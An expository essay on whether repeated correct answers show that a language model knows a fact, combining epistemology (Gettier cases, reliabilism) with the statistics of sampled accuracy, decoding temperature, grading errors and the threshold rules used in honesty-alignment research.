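# When repeated correct answers show that a language model knows a fact

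## The question and what counts as knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Training spreads whatever the model learns about history or chemistry across billions of numbers, called weights, rather than storing it in a table of facts that anyone can look up. Researchers who want to find out whether a model knows a fact therefore tend to question it, often by asking the same question many times and counting the correct answers. The share of correct answers, k out of n, is the model's *sampled accuracy* on that question. When the share is high enough, they say that the model knows the fact.

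Suppose we ask a language model ten times what year Elizabeth I of England died. It answers 1603, the correct year, seven times, 1601 twice and 1605 once. Does the model know the answer?

There is a decent case that the model knows the year. A model with no information about Elizabeth would have hundreds of years to choose from, and would be very unlikely to pick the right one seven times out of ten. But most people would think a witness who gave the right date seven times in a morning and a wrong one three times only half remembered it. Whether the witness is a fair comparison depends on why the model's ten answers differ and on what knowing a fact requires.

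### Why ten tries give different answers

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the rule that turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

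where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the *temperature*. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. It can pick by drawing at random according to the probabilities, which is sampling. Or it can always take the most probable token, which is *greedy decoding*. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to decode greedily, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

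Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The first token has a probability of 0.869 at temperature 0.5, 0.637 at temperature 1 and 0.453 at temperature 2. Their tokens are the possible moves of a customer-service program. If the first token were instead the correct year, the same model with the same scores would be right about 87, 64 or 45 times in a hundred at these temperatures, and every time under greedy decoding, though none of these settings has anything to do with Elizabeth.

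Most answers are several tokens long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it. The true chance of a correct answer, p, is the sum of those products over every string that a grader would accept ("1603", "She died in 1603", "In March 1603"). Nobody can list all those strings, so researchers estimate p by drawing *resamples*, which are further answers from the same model to the same prompt with only the random draw changed. Seven correct answers out of ten gives a rough estimate of p. The estimate describes the model at one temperature, so a claim of knowledge based on it also depends on that temperature.

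In practice, some variation remains even with greedy decoding, which should eliminate it. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines prompted a Qwen model a thousand times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

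The texts differed because computers round as they add. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order changes with the number of requests a server is handling at once. When the engineers kept the order constant, all thousand texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced similar differences to the type and number of processors, and found that they almost vanish at higher numerical precision.

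Queens is part of New York City, so in the Feynman case both versions are true. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the rounding can change a token only where the top two scores are close. This matters more when 1603 and 1601 are nearly tied than when the model strongly favours one answer, and with a near tie anyone would hesitate to say that the model knows the fact.

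### True belief without luck

Philosophers mostly start from the idea that a person can know something only if it is true and they believe it, though a few reject the belief requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) shows why these two requirements are not enough. William flips a coin and is confident, for no particular reason, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he didn't know it would, because he was making a lucky guess.

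The traditional remedy is to add that the believer must have a justification. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) shows that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. He has good evidence for his belief, and it is true, but the coins that make it true are his own, which he never counted.

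Philosophers have tried many repairs since, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports no consensus that any of them succeeds. Three conditions from that search matter for language models, because each gives a fairly definite thing to look for:

- **Reliability**: the belief comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs.
- **Safety**: the believer could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief on the same basis.
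- **Sensitivity**: the believer would not hold the belief if it were false.

Researchers who count correct answers might mean something less demanding by "know". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "lightweight" sense of the word. If someone asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, a natural reply is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some philosophers accept this as a real sense of "know", and others call it loose talk.

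The lightweight sense of "knows" would leave little to argue about, but it was made for students who answer once. Applied to the ten tries, it implies that the model knows the date, then doesn't know it, then knows it again, even though the model hasn't changed. People who label a question "known" also usually want to rely on that label for the next answer, and a tally of past answers supports this only if those answers weren't correct by luck.

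### What could stand in for belief

All of this assumes that the knower has beliefs. In a language model, at least three things could play the role that belief plays in a person.

The simplest view is that a model believes whatever it states. On that view, the model in the example held three different beliefs about Elizabeth's death within ten tries, and each lasted for one answer. Belief defined this way is easy to observe but very unstable.

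A second candidate is confidence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) say that a model believes a proposition when it assigns high confidence to it relative to the alternatives. They compare it with the alternatives because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. Here the model gives 1603 a probability of 0.7 on every try, including the three that come out wrong. But 0.7 may be too low. The kind of belief that knowledge requires is usually taken to be close to being sure, and a person who put the chance of 1603 at 70 percent would probably not claim to be sure.

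The confidence view also creates a problem for the whole method. If belief is relative confidence, then sampled accuracy on a question largely measures how strongly the model believes the right answer, and the answer key establishes that the answer is true. Counting correct answers can therefore show that the model has a true belief, but it takes a separate argument to show that the belief is knowledge and not just correct by luck.

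The third candidate is an underlying state that guides many different answers. If the model holds that Elizabeth died in 1603, that should also affect how it responds when someone asks who ruled England in 1604 or offers it a bet. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal of this kind by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who want attributions of belief to meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use rather than rest on a single verbal report.

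In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave a model 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the responses, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses.

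The predictions were good for highly capable models, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, but much worse for weaker models. For the best models, asking for a probability alone recovered over 90 percent of the predictive power of the full set of responses. This is good evidence that strong models have something that functions as a belief, at least in matters of judgement. None of the three areas tests recall of a plain fact such as a date.

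In one of their side experiments, two models reasoned about each case several times and gave several probability estimates after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. So when a model reasons before it answers, ten tries may not all measure the same belief, because some of the spread can come from reasoning that led the model to different views. This presumably happens less with a question about a date than with one about a werewolf.

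### The objection that models believe nothing

A sceptic can reject all three candidates by arguing that knowledge requires belief and that a language model has no beliefs, so it knows nothing however often it is right. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, the output "1603" is not an assertion about Elizabeth. A grader could still match the string against an answer key, but the match would not show that the model had got anything right.

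One reply is to reject the first premise. In a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man called Albert taking a quiz on English history. Albert correctly gives 1603 as the year Elizabeth I died, but he thinks he is guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he must have learned these facts and not forgotten them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Other philosophers answer that Albert believes it tacitly, or that he doesn't know it. Radford relies on a record of correct answers, though across many questions rather than ten tries at one.

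The more common reply is that a functional notion of belief is enough. Smolin and Wilder take one such notion, interpretationism, from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, a system has a belief if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend talk of beliefs in language models against several sceptical arguments, including the worry that a system trained only on text cannot represent the world outside it. But they find the evidence suggestive, not decisive, that language models have the plans of action that a full psychology of belief and desire requires.

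Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that interpretationists define belief exactly as Chalmers defines quasi-belief. Chalmers, however, only stipulates this definition and makes no claim about what belief is.

The stipulation is enough for asking what repeated correct answers show, because reliability, safety and sensitivity apply to any state that can be right or wrong and that comes about in a particular way. The philosopher Fred Dretske used reliability to explain how a frog or a dog could know things without being able to justify them. A sceptic who denies that models believe anything can read "knows" as "quasi-knows" throughout, and will still face the same puzzle about the seven right answers and the three wrong ones.

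### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues made the fullest attempt to apply philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models. They took five definitions, wrote a version of each for models, and asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with a short informal statement of each. The paper's abstract reports 100 respondents, but its results section reports 105. About half were philosophers and 36 percent were computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "disagree" means a 1 or 2.

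| Definition, and the philosopher cited for it | A model knows a fact if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | the fact is true, and the model believes it and all that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | the fact is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
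| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the model's "knowledge bank" includes the fact | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | the fact is true, and the model believes it from a cause that aims only at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive accuracy (Austin) | the model probably meets the true-belief definition, both for this fact and for relevant facts that follow from it | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

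A model can know a fact under some of these definitions and not under others. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Those last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It meets the justification definition because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and the predictive-accuracy definition because the rule that mammals do not lay eggs holds for nearly all mammals.

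It is a little harsh to count that as a failure. Many zoologists would say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a generalisation, and nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The example is also old. Smolin and Wilder did not repeat it, but they found that more capable models give more coherent responses, which suggests that such contradictions should be rarer now.

Fierro and colleagues criticize how their own field tests for knowledge. Most of the studies they reviewed gave a model a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and counted the fact as known if the model filled the blank correctly. This test requires a correct answer to only one wording and doesn't check whether the model's other answers are consistent with it. Sampled accuracy uses more than one answer, but if every resample uses the same prompt, it doesn't check that consistency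 either.

The survey also asked whether language models know anything. Among philosophers, 54 percent said no and 11 percent said yes; among computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24 percent of philosophers and 55 percent of computer scientists said yes. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through mailing lists, and they were judging the models of 2024. The survey stated the true-belief definition without its consistency requirement, so the philosophers who rejected it may have been rejecting a weaker definition than the one Fierro and colleagues go on to use.

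None of the five definitions that Fierro and colleagues formalise requires safety, meaning that the model could not easily have answered wrongly, or sensitivity, meaning that it would have answered differently had the fact been different. They cite Nozick for justified true belief, although he defended the sensitivity condition. The virtue definition, the favourite among the philosophers, comes closest to ruling out luck, since a true belief reached by accident fails it. Fierro and colleagues say that how to test a language model for intellectual virtue is an open question.

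## How sampled accuracy is turned into a verdict

Researchers who sort questions into known and unknown seldom start from definitions like these. Most follow a short procedure:

1. Choose a question that has an agreed answer, and a prompt in which to ask it.
2. Set the temperature.
3. Draw n answers, starting afresh each time.
4. Grade each answer against the answer key.
5. Divide the number of correct answers, k, by n.
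6. Compare the result with a threshold, τ. If k/n is at least τ, label the question "known" for this model, and otherwise label it "unknown".

Every step involves a choice, and researchers have chosen differently. As a result, the model in the opening example, with seven correct answers out of ten, counts as knowing when Elizabeth died under some published rules but not under others.

### From an estimate to a rule

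The usual starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "the probability that I know". They used the share of the model's own answers to each question that were correct at temperature 1 as the training target.

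The model answered each question from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, 30 times. The prompt began with ten other trivia questions and their answers so that the model would reply in the same short form, and a program compared each reply with the answer key. If 20 of the 30 replies were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know".

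Training on these mixed copies needed no threshold. Kadavath and colleagues used one only to measure how well the predictions separated the questions that the model knew from the rest. They usually counted a question as known if more than half of the model's answers were correct. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model got few problems right more than half the time, so they sometimes lowered the threshold to a quarter to have enough problems in each group to compare. That is no reason to think that knowing an answer requires less accuracy in maths than in trivia.

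Sampled accuracy is an estimate of p, the true chance of a correct answer. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls p "expected accuracy" and defines it as the share of correct answers over infinitely many draws. The paper also shows that one draw reveals little about p, since expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 among questions that a model got wrong on a single try.

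Researchers turned the estimate into a yes-or-no rule when they began training models to decline questions they couldn't answer, because they had to decide which questions those were. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 and set the threshold τ at 0.1, so one correct answer was enough for a question to count as known. They write that this rule tests whether a model can "consistently" give the correct answer, but a model can pass it while getting nine of the ten answers wrong. Elsewhere they describe the rule more accurately, as encouraging a model to answer whenever it can be right at least once in ten attempts. They also acknowledge that outward behaviour only approximates what a model knows.

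Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also drew ten answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1, but counted the model as knowing the answer only if all ten were correct. They say they chose this rule for simplicity. Under it, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, counted as knowing the answers to 45 percent of their TriviaQA test questions and 25 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

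Newer work falls between these extremes or avoids a verdict. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as known if at least seven of ten answers are correct and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leaves out the questions in between. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) draws 20 answers and trains the model to predict the share that are correct, without using a threshold.

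### Four categories in place of two

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, built a finer scheme called SliCK. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, with questions made from the public database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?". For each question they wrote ten prompts, each starting with four other random questions of the same type and their answers. They took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 from each prompt, for 170 answers per question.

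They write P(T = 0) for the share of correct greedy answers and P(T > 0) for the share of correct samples. The four categories are then:

- **HighlyKnown**: P(T = 0) = 1. All ten greedy answers are correct.
- **MaybeKnown**: 0 < P(T = 0) < 1. Some greedy answers are correct and others are wrong.
- **WeaklyKnown**: P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) > 0. Every greedy answer is wrong, but at least one sample is correct.
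- **Unknown**: P(T = 0) = 0 and P(T > 0) = 0. All 170 answers are wrong.

Gekhman and colleagues report that 24 percent of the questions were HighlyKnown, 23 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 36 percent Unknown. (The counts in their appendix come to 24, 25, 17 and 34 percent.)

The capital of Toledo District in Belize was MaybeKnown. The greedy answer was Punta Gorda, which is correct, with some prompts and Belmopan with others. Scott McGrew's occupation was WeaklyKnown. The greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the samples.

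Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model which sometimes produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. That inference seems too generous in McGrew's case. Journalism is a common occupation, and a model guessing occupations would probably produce it at least once in 160 samples without any information about McGrew.

The Unknown label has better support. After the researchers trained the model further on other questions, it answered no more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly. When they used fewer than ten prompts to assign the label, the model answered more of the questions labeled Unknown correctly, so the extra prompts had prevented some questions from being mislabeled.

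The table shows the verdict each rule would give on a question the model answers correctly seven times out of ten, if that share held under the rule's own settings.

| Rule | Answers per question | "Known" if | Verdict on seven out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 30 | more than half are correct (for some maths, more than a quarter) | known |
| Yang, Chern and colleagues | 10 | at least 1 in 10 is correct | known |
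| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | all are correct | unknown |
| Gekhman and colleagues | 170, over ten prompts | at least one is correct | known, but in any of three categories |
| Yang, Qiu and colleagues | 10 | at least 7 are correct | known, with none to spare |
| Ni and colleagues | 20, plus one greedy | no threshold | 0.7 |

Sampled accuracy does not determine the SliCK category, which depends on the greedy answers. If the greedy answer is 1603 under all ten prompts, the date is HighlyKnown, even though three samples in ten are wrong.

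### How much ten answers can establish

Suppose that the grading is perfect and the settings stay fixed. Each resample is then correct with the same chance p, whatever the other resamples turn out to be, and the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution:

probability of k correct out of n = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With seven correct answers out of ten, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, so the model might usually be wrong about Elizabeth or almost always right.

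A model can score ten out of ten even if p, its chance of answering correctly on each try, is well below 1. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is p¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.74. Ten out of ten is therefore good evidence that p is above 0.74 (the one-sided 95 percent lower bound), but not that it is above 0.9. Showing that p is above 0.9 at the same confidence level would take 29 correct answers in a row.

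The next table turns this round and gives the chance that a question passes each rule, for different values of p.

| True chance of a correct answer, p | At least 1 of 10 | At least 7 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | over 99.9% | 65% | 3% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 99% | 35% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

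The strictest rule, ten-of-ten, requires every sampled answer to be correct, so a model that answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time fails it about 65 percent of the time. The loosest rule, one-of-ten, requires at least one correct answer, so a model that is right only 5 percent of the time passes it about 40 percent of the time.

The seven-of-ten rule is unreliable when p is near the threshold. If p is exactly 0.7, two researchers who each draw ten answers from the same model to the same question will reach different verdicts about 46 percent of the time.

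Drawing more answers helps, but slowly. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), which estimates how often a model solves a problem when the worked examples in its prompt vary at random, gives a general bound (Hoeffding's inequality). In the notation used here, it is:

probability that k/n misses p by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Under this bound, it takes 185 answers to guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the estimate lies within 0.1 of p. The paper also notes that drawing more answers makes labels more reliable except for questions close to the threshold, where any hard label is ambiguous. If p is 0.75 and the threshold τ is 0.7, the chance of the right label rises from 78 percent with ten answers to about 90 percent with a hundred. If p is exactly at the threshold, the verdict stays close to a coin toss regardless of the number of answers.

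Yang, Qiu and colleagues reasonably exclude questions with intermediate sampled accuracy. A question with p at 0.5 is then labeled "known" 17 percent of the time, labeled "unknown" 17 percent of the time, and excluded 66 percent of the time. This gives cleaner training data, but no verdict on many of the cases people would argue about.

More draws also change what the two extreme rules mean. If every answer must be correct, a question with p at 0.99 passes 90 percent of the time with ten draws but only 37 percent with a hundred. If one correct answer is enough, a question with p at 0.05 passes 99 percent of the time with a hundred draws. A fixed τ of 0.1 also requires one correct answer in ten draws, but it requires ten in a hundred, and the same question then passes only 3 percent of the time.

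"Never correct" means only "never correct in this many tries". *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero in n tries, and its experiments used at least 16,384 answers per maths problem for each model. In SliCK, a question with a 1 percent chance of a correct answer per sample would still get at least one correct answer in 160 samples about 80 percent of the time, and so would not be labelled Unknown.

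All these calculations treat the answers as repeated draws with a single p. This is reasonable for resamples of one prompt, but less so for SliCK's 160 samples, which come from ten prompts that may each have a different p. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) says that a simple count is appropriate only when the repeats are interchangeable measurements of the same thing, and recommends keeping the results separate if some prompts are known to be more reliable than others. It also warns that repeated answers from one model can share the same systematic errors. A model that has learned the wrong year will repeat it ten times, and that agreement is no evidence that the year is right.

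### How the settings move the result

The same model can get a different verdict at a different temperature. If the top token in Hydari and Iqbal's toy case is the correct answer, the question passes the seven-of-ten rule 97 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, 48 percent at temperature 1 and 11 percent at temperature 2. It passes the ten-of-ten rule 25 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 and 1 percent at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it always passes both rules.

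Other sampling settings also affect the result. Cheng and colleagues set one of them, top-p, to 0.9. At each step, the program draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least 0.9. Suppose one token settles the answer and the correct token has a probability of 0.92. Without top-p, ten draws would all be correct only 43 percent of the time. With it, the program discards every other token, so all ten draws are always correct. Their rule is therefore less strict than it looks when the model already strongly favours the right answer.

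The labels may also describe a different setting from the one in which people use the model. Yang, Chern and colleagues labelled questions with answers drawn at temperature 1 but tested their trained models at temperature 0. A model that gives 1603 seven times in ten at temperature 1 would probably give it every time at temperature 0. If it gave that date only once in ten tries, it would probably never give it at temperature 0, but the date would still be labelled as known.

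The wording around the question also affects accuracy. In their tests, switching from a plain question-and-answer prompt to one that told the model it could say it wasn't able to answer cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA from 69 to 45 percent. Qwen-Chat-7B fell from 44 to 1.5 percent because it stopped giving valid replies. With the second prompt, a threshold rule would have classed almost every fact as unknown to Qwen. Both models date from 2023, and current models follow instructions much better, so a collapse like Qwen's should now be rare. A prompt that invites a model to decline could still lower the count of correct answers, since the model may decline when its guess would have been right.

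Grading is the least visible source of error. Gekhman and colleagues accepted an answer only if it matched the key exactly. When they checked 100 rejected answers by hand, ten were not really wrong. Six were paraphrases of the key, and four were more or less specific than it. Cheng and colleagues looked for the correct answer anywhere in the response, a method that agrees with human graders about 90 percent of the time on TriviaQA. This avoids some false rejections, but it would also accept a response that mentioned the correct answer but denied it.

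Grading matters more for better models because they make fewer real errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined every apparent error that two recent models made on 100 TriviaQA questions. Four of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors were correct answers, as were three of Claude Sonnet 5's 12. The paper also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. These corrections raised accuracy from 86 to 91 percent for DeepSeek and from 88 to 92 percent for Claude.

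A grading error rate of a few percent has little effect on an average over many questions, but a grading error can change the verdict on a single question. Grading errors also tend to repeat. If a model always answers "NYC" and the key accepts only "New York City", all ten answers are marked wrong, and drawing more won't reveal the problem. Sometimes the key itself is at fault. TriviaQA gives "true" as the answer to whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, but Yang, Chern and colleagues found no conclusive evidence either way. A model that always answered that the evidence is inconclusive would be counted as not knowing.

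### Where to set the threshold

Even with perfect grading and unlimited draws, someone would still have to choose the threshold τ. Changing the rule can change the labels of a large share of questions, since about 40 percent of those in SliCK were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. The choice would hardly matter if nearly every question had a p close to 0 or 1, because any threshold in between would give the same labels.

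*KA2L* (2026) fits its threshold to data. It scores how far ten answers differ in meaning, then chooses the cut-off that minimises a squared error. The cut-off therefore depends on the questions in the set and on the choice of error. The score also measures agreement rather than correctness, so ten identical wrong answers would fall on the "known" side. Such a cut-off can be a good way to divide a set of questions into two groups, but it doesn't show that knowledge begins there.

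The truthfulness score used by Cheng and colleagues can compare two training methods at the same threshold τ, but it can't be used to choose the τ that produces the best model, because τ affects how responses are scored. They counted a response as "truthful" if the model gave a correct answer or declined a question labelled "unknown". They found that a higher τ made their trained model more truthful, but raising τ also labels more questions "unknown", so more refusals count as truthful. If τ were so high that every question was labelled "unknown", a model that declined everything would score 100 percent.

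Yang, Qiu and colleagues report that their method reduced false answers about equally well across a range of thresholds. Engineers therefore needn't worry much about the exact threshold, but the training results are also not evidence that knowledge starts at seven in ten rather than at another threshold in that range.

The most promising proposal is to let the threshold depend on the stakes. Suppose that a correct answer is worth B to the person asking, a wrong one costs them C, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. On average, an answer is worth pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when

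p > C / (B + C)

and the expression on the right can serve as τ. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, τ is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, τ is 0.9. The τ of 0.1 that Yang, Chern and colleagues chose would suit someone who gains nine times as much from a right answer as they lose from a wrong one. A τ of exactly 1 would suit only someone for whom no number of right answers could make up for one mistake.

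Both groups lean towards this view. Yang, Chern and colleagues suggest a higher threshold where users care most about trustworthiness. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on labels from ten thresholds, with a line in each prompt stating how cautious to be. Users can then ask for the strictest setting if they can't tolerate factual errors, or the loosest if they would rather have more answers, without retraining the model.

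The best threshold depends on what happens to the cases that fall below it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automatic judge that grades other AI systems' answers. It keeps its own verdict when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a fallback, such as a more expensive model. On the same set of examples, the best threshold ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 depending only on which fallback was available. For a model that answers questions, the alternative to answering might be a web search, a human expert or nothing at all, and the best τ would differ for each.

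This seems right as a rule for when a model should answer, but it has a problem as an account of what a model knows when the penalty for wrong answers is low. In a quiz with no penalty, C and τ are both zero, so the model would count as knowing the answer to every question it had any chance of getting right. Guessing is sensible in such a quiz, but people who guess because wrong answers aren't penalized don't thereby know the answer.

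Low thresholds also fit badly with the idea that belief is relative confidence. A model might give 1603 a probability of 0.1 and 1601 a probability of 0.9. On that view, it believes that Elizabeth died in 1601, yet the one-of-ten rule would probably count it as knowing that she died in 1603. Higher stakes could still raise the threshold for knowledge, but whatever the stakes, the right answer should at least be more probable than any wrong one.

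The proposal is more plausible when the stakes are high. Some philosophers hold that whether a person knows something depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong, a view called pragmatic encroachment. They would accept that a model with seven correct answers out of ten might know a date when it is needed for a casual conversation but not when it is needed for an inscription on a monument. Others would say that the model's knowledge is the same in both cases and only the amount of checking people should do differs.

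A fixed label such as "known" fits the proposal poorly, because researchers usually attach it before they know who will ask the question or how serious a mistake would be. A user also can't tell from the label alone whether the model was right ten times out of ten or only once. If researchers keep the sampled accuracy and the number of draws, anyone can apply their own threshold later.

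## Reliabilism and the choice of process

Reliability looks like the easiest of the three conditions meant to rule out luck to test by counting answers. In the simplest version of process reliabilism, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a person knows something if and only if they believe it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. If the process is "this model answering this question", its reliability is p, and sampled accuracy estimates p.

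In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) reached reliabilism by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truths. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process that formed it produces true beliefs. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away, because beliefs based on distant glimpses are wrong more often.

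Goldman's reliabilism would appeal to someone who counts correct answers. He defines a process as something that turns inputs into outputs, which describes a language model fairly well, and he doesn't require believers to defend their beliefs. He also accepts that a process can justify beliefs even if it sometimes goes wrong, and he leaves open exactly how reliable it must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs must be above a half, and presumably well above it. By that standard, seven correct answers out of ten might be enough, but the threshold that Yang, Chern and colleagues used, one out of ten, would be too low.

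Goldman's theory concerns the reliability of a process, but asking a model the same question many times may reveal very little about the process that produces its answers.

### A model that always answers "Paris"

We ask three imaginary models for the capitals of 20 countries, asking about each country ten times. The first answers "Paris" whenever anyone asks it for a capital. The second is right seven times in ten on every country. The third is always right on 18 countries, including France, and always wrong on the other two.

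| Model | France | The other 19 countries | All 20 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Paris" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 190 | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Right seven times in ten on each | 7 of 10 | 133 of 190 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Always right on 18, always wrong on two | 10 of 10 | 170 of 190 | 180 of 200 (90%) |

If we look only at France, the first and third models are indistinguishable. Both count as knowing the answer under every threshold rule. Drawing a thousand answers wouldn't help, because the first model would get all thousand right. Under a ten-of-ten rule, the first model counts as knowing the capital of France and the second doesn't, although the second is 14 times as accurate across the set.

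Almost nobody would say that the first model knows the capital of France, because it would have given the same answer about Peru. A researcher who looked at all 200 answers would notice this immediately, but a procedure that labels each question separately would still mark the capital of France as known. A model that named every country's largest city would be harder to detect, since it would be right about France and Japan but wrong about Australia.

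Goldman wrote that if we describe a process so narrowly that it happens only once, it is bound to be either completely reliable or completely unreliable. With resampling, the process happens more than once, because the model can answer the same question many times. But under greedy decoding it will normally give the same answer each time, so its accuracy on the question is 1 if that answer is true and 0 if it is false. Reliability was supposed to be something that a true belief needs in addition to being true, but here any true answer would automatically count as reliable.

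Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition* deals with this example by combining two kinds of reliability in its account of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations closely linked to the one at hand, from global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a process. Resampling one question measures a kind of local reliability, and the always-Paris model does perfectly on it. But the model's global reliability is terrible if we measure it across capitals, so on this account it doesn't know the capital of France.

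Global reliability depends on which questions it is measured across. The figure of 5 percent comes from counting 20 countries equally. With 195 countries it would be about 0.5 percent, and if 300 of every 1,000 questions that users ask about capitals concern France, it would be 30 percent. The philosopher William Alston proposed that a type of process is reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations we typically encounter. Conee and Feldman (1998) remark in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that it is not clear who "we" are. A model's typical situation might be a user's question or a benchmark question, and these can be very different.

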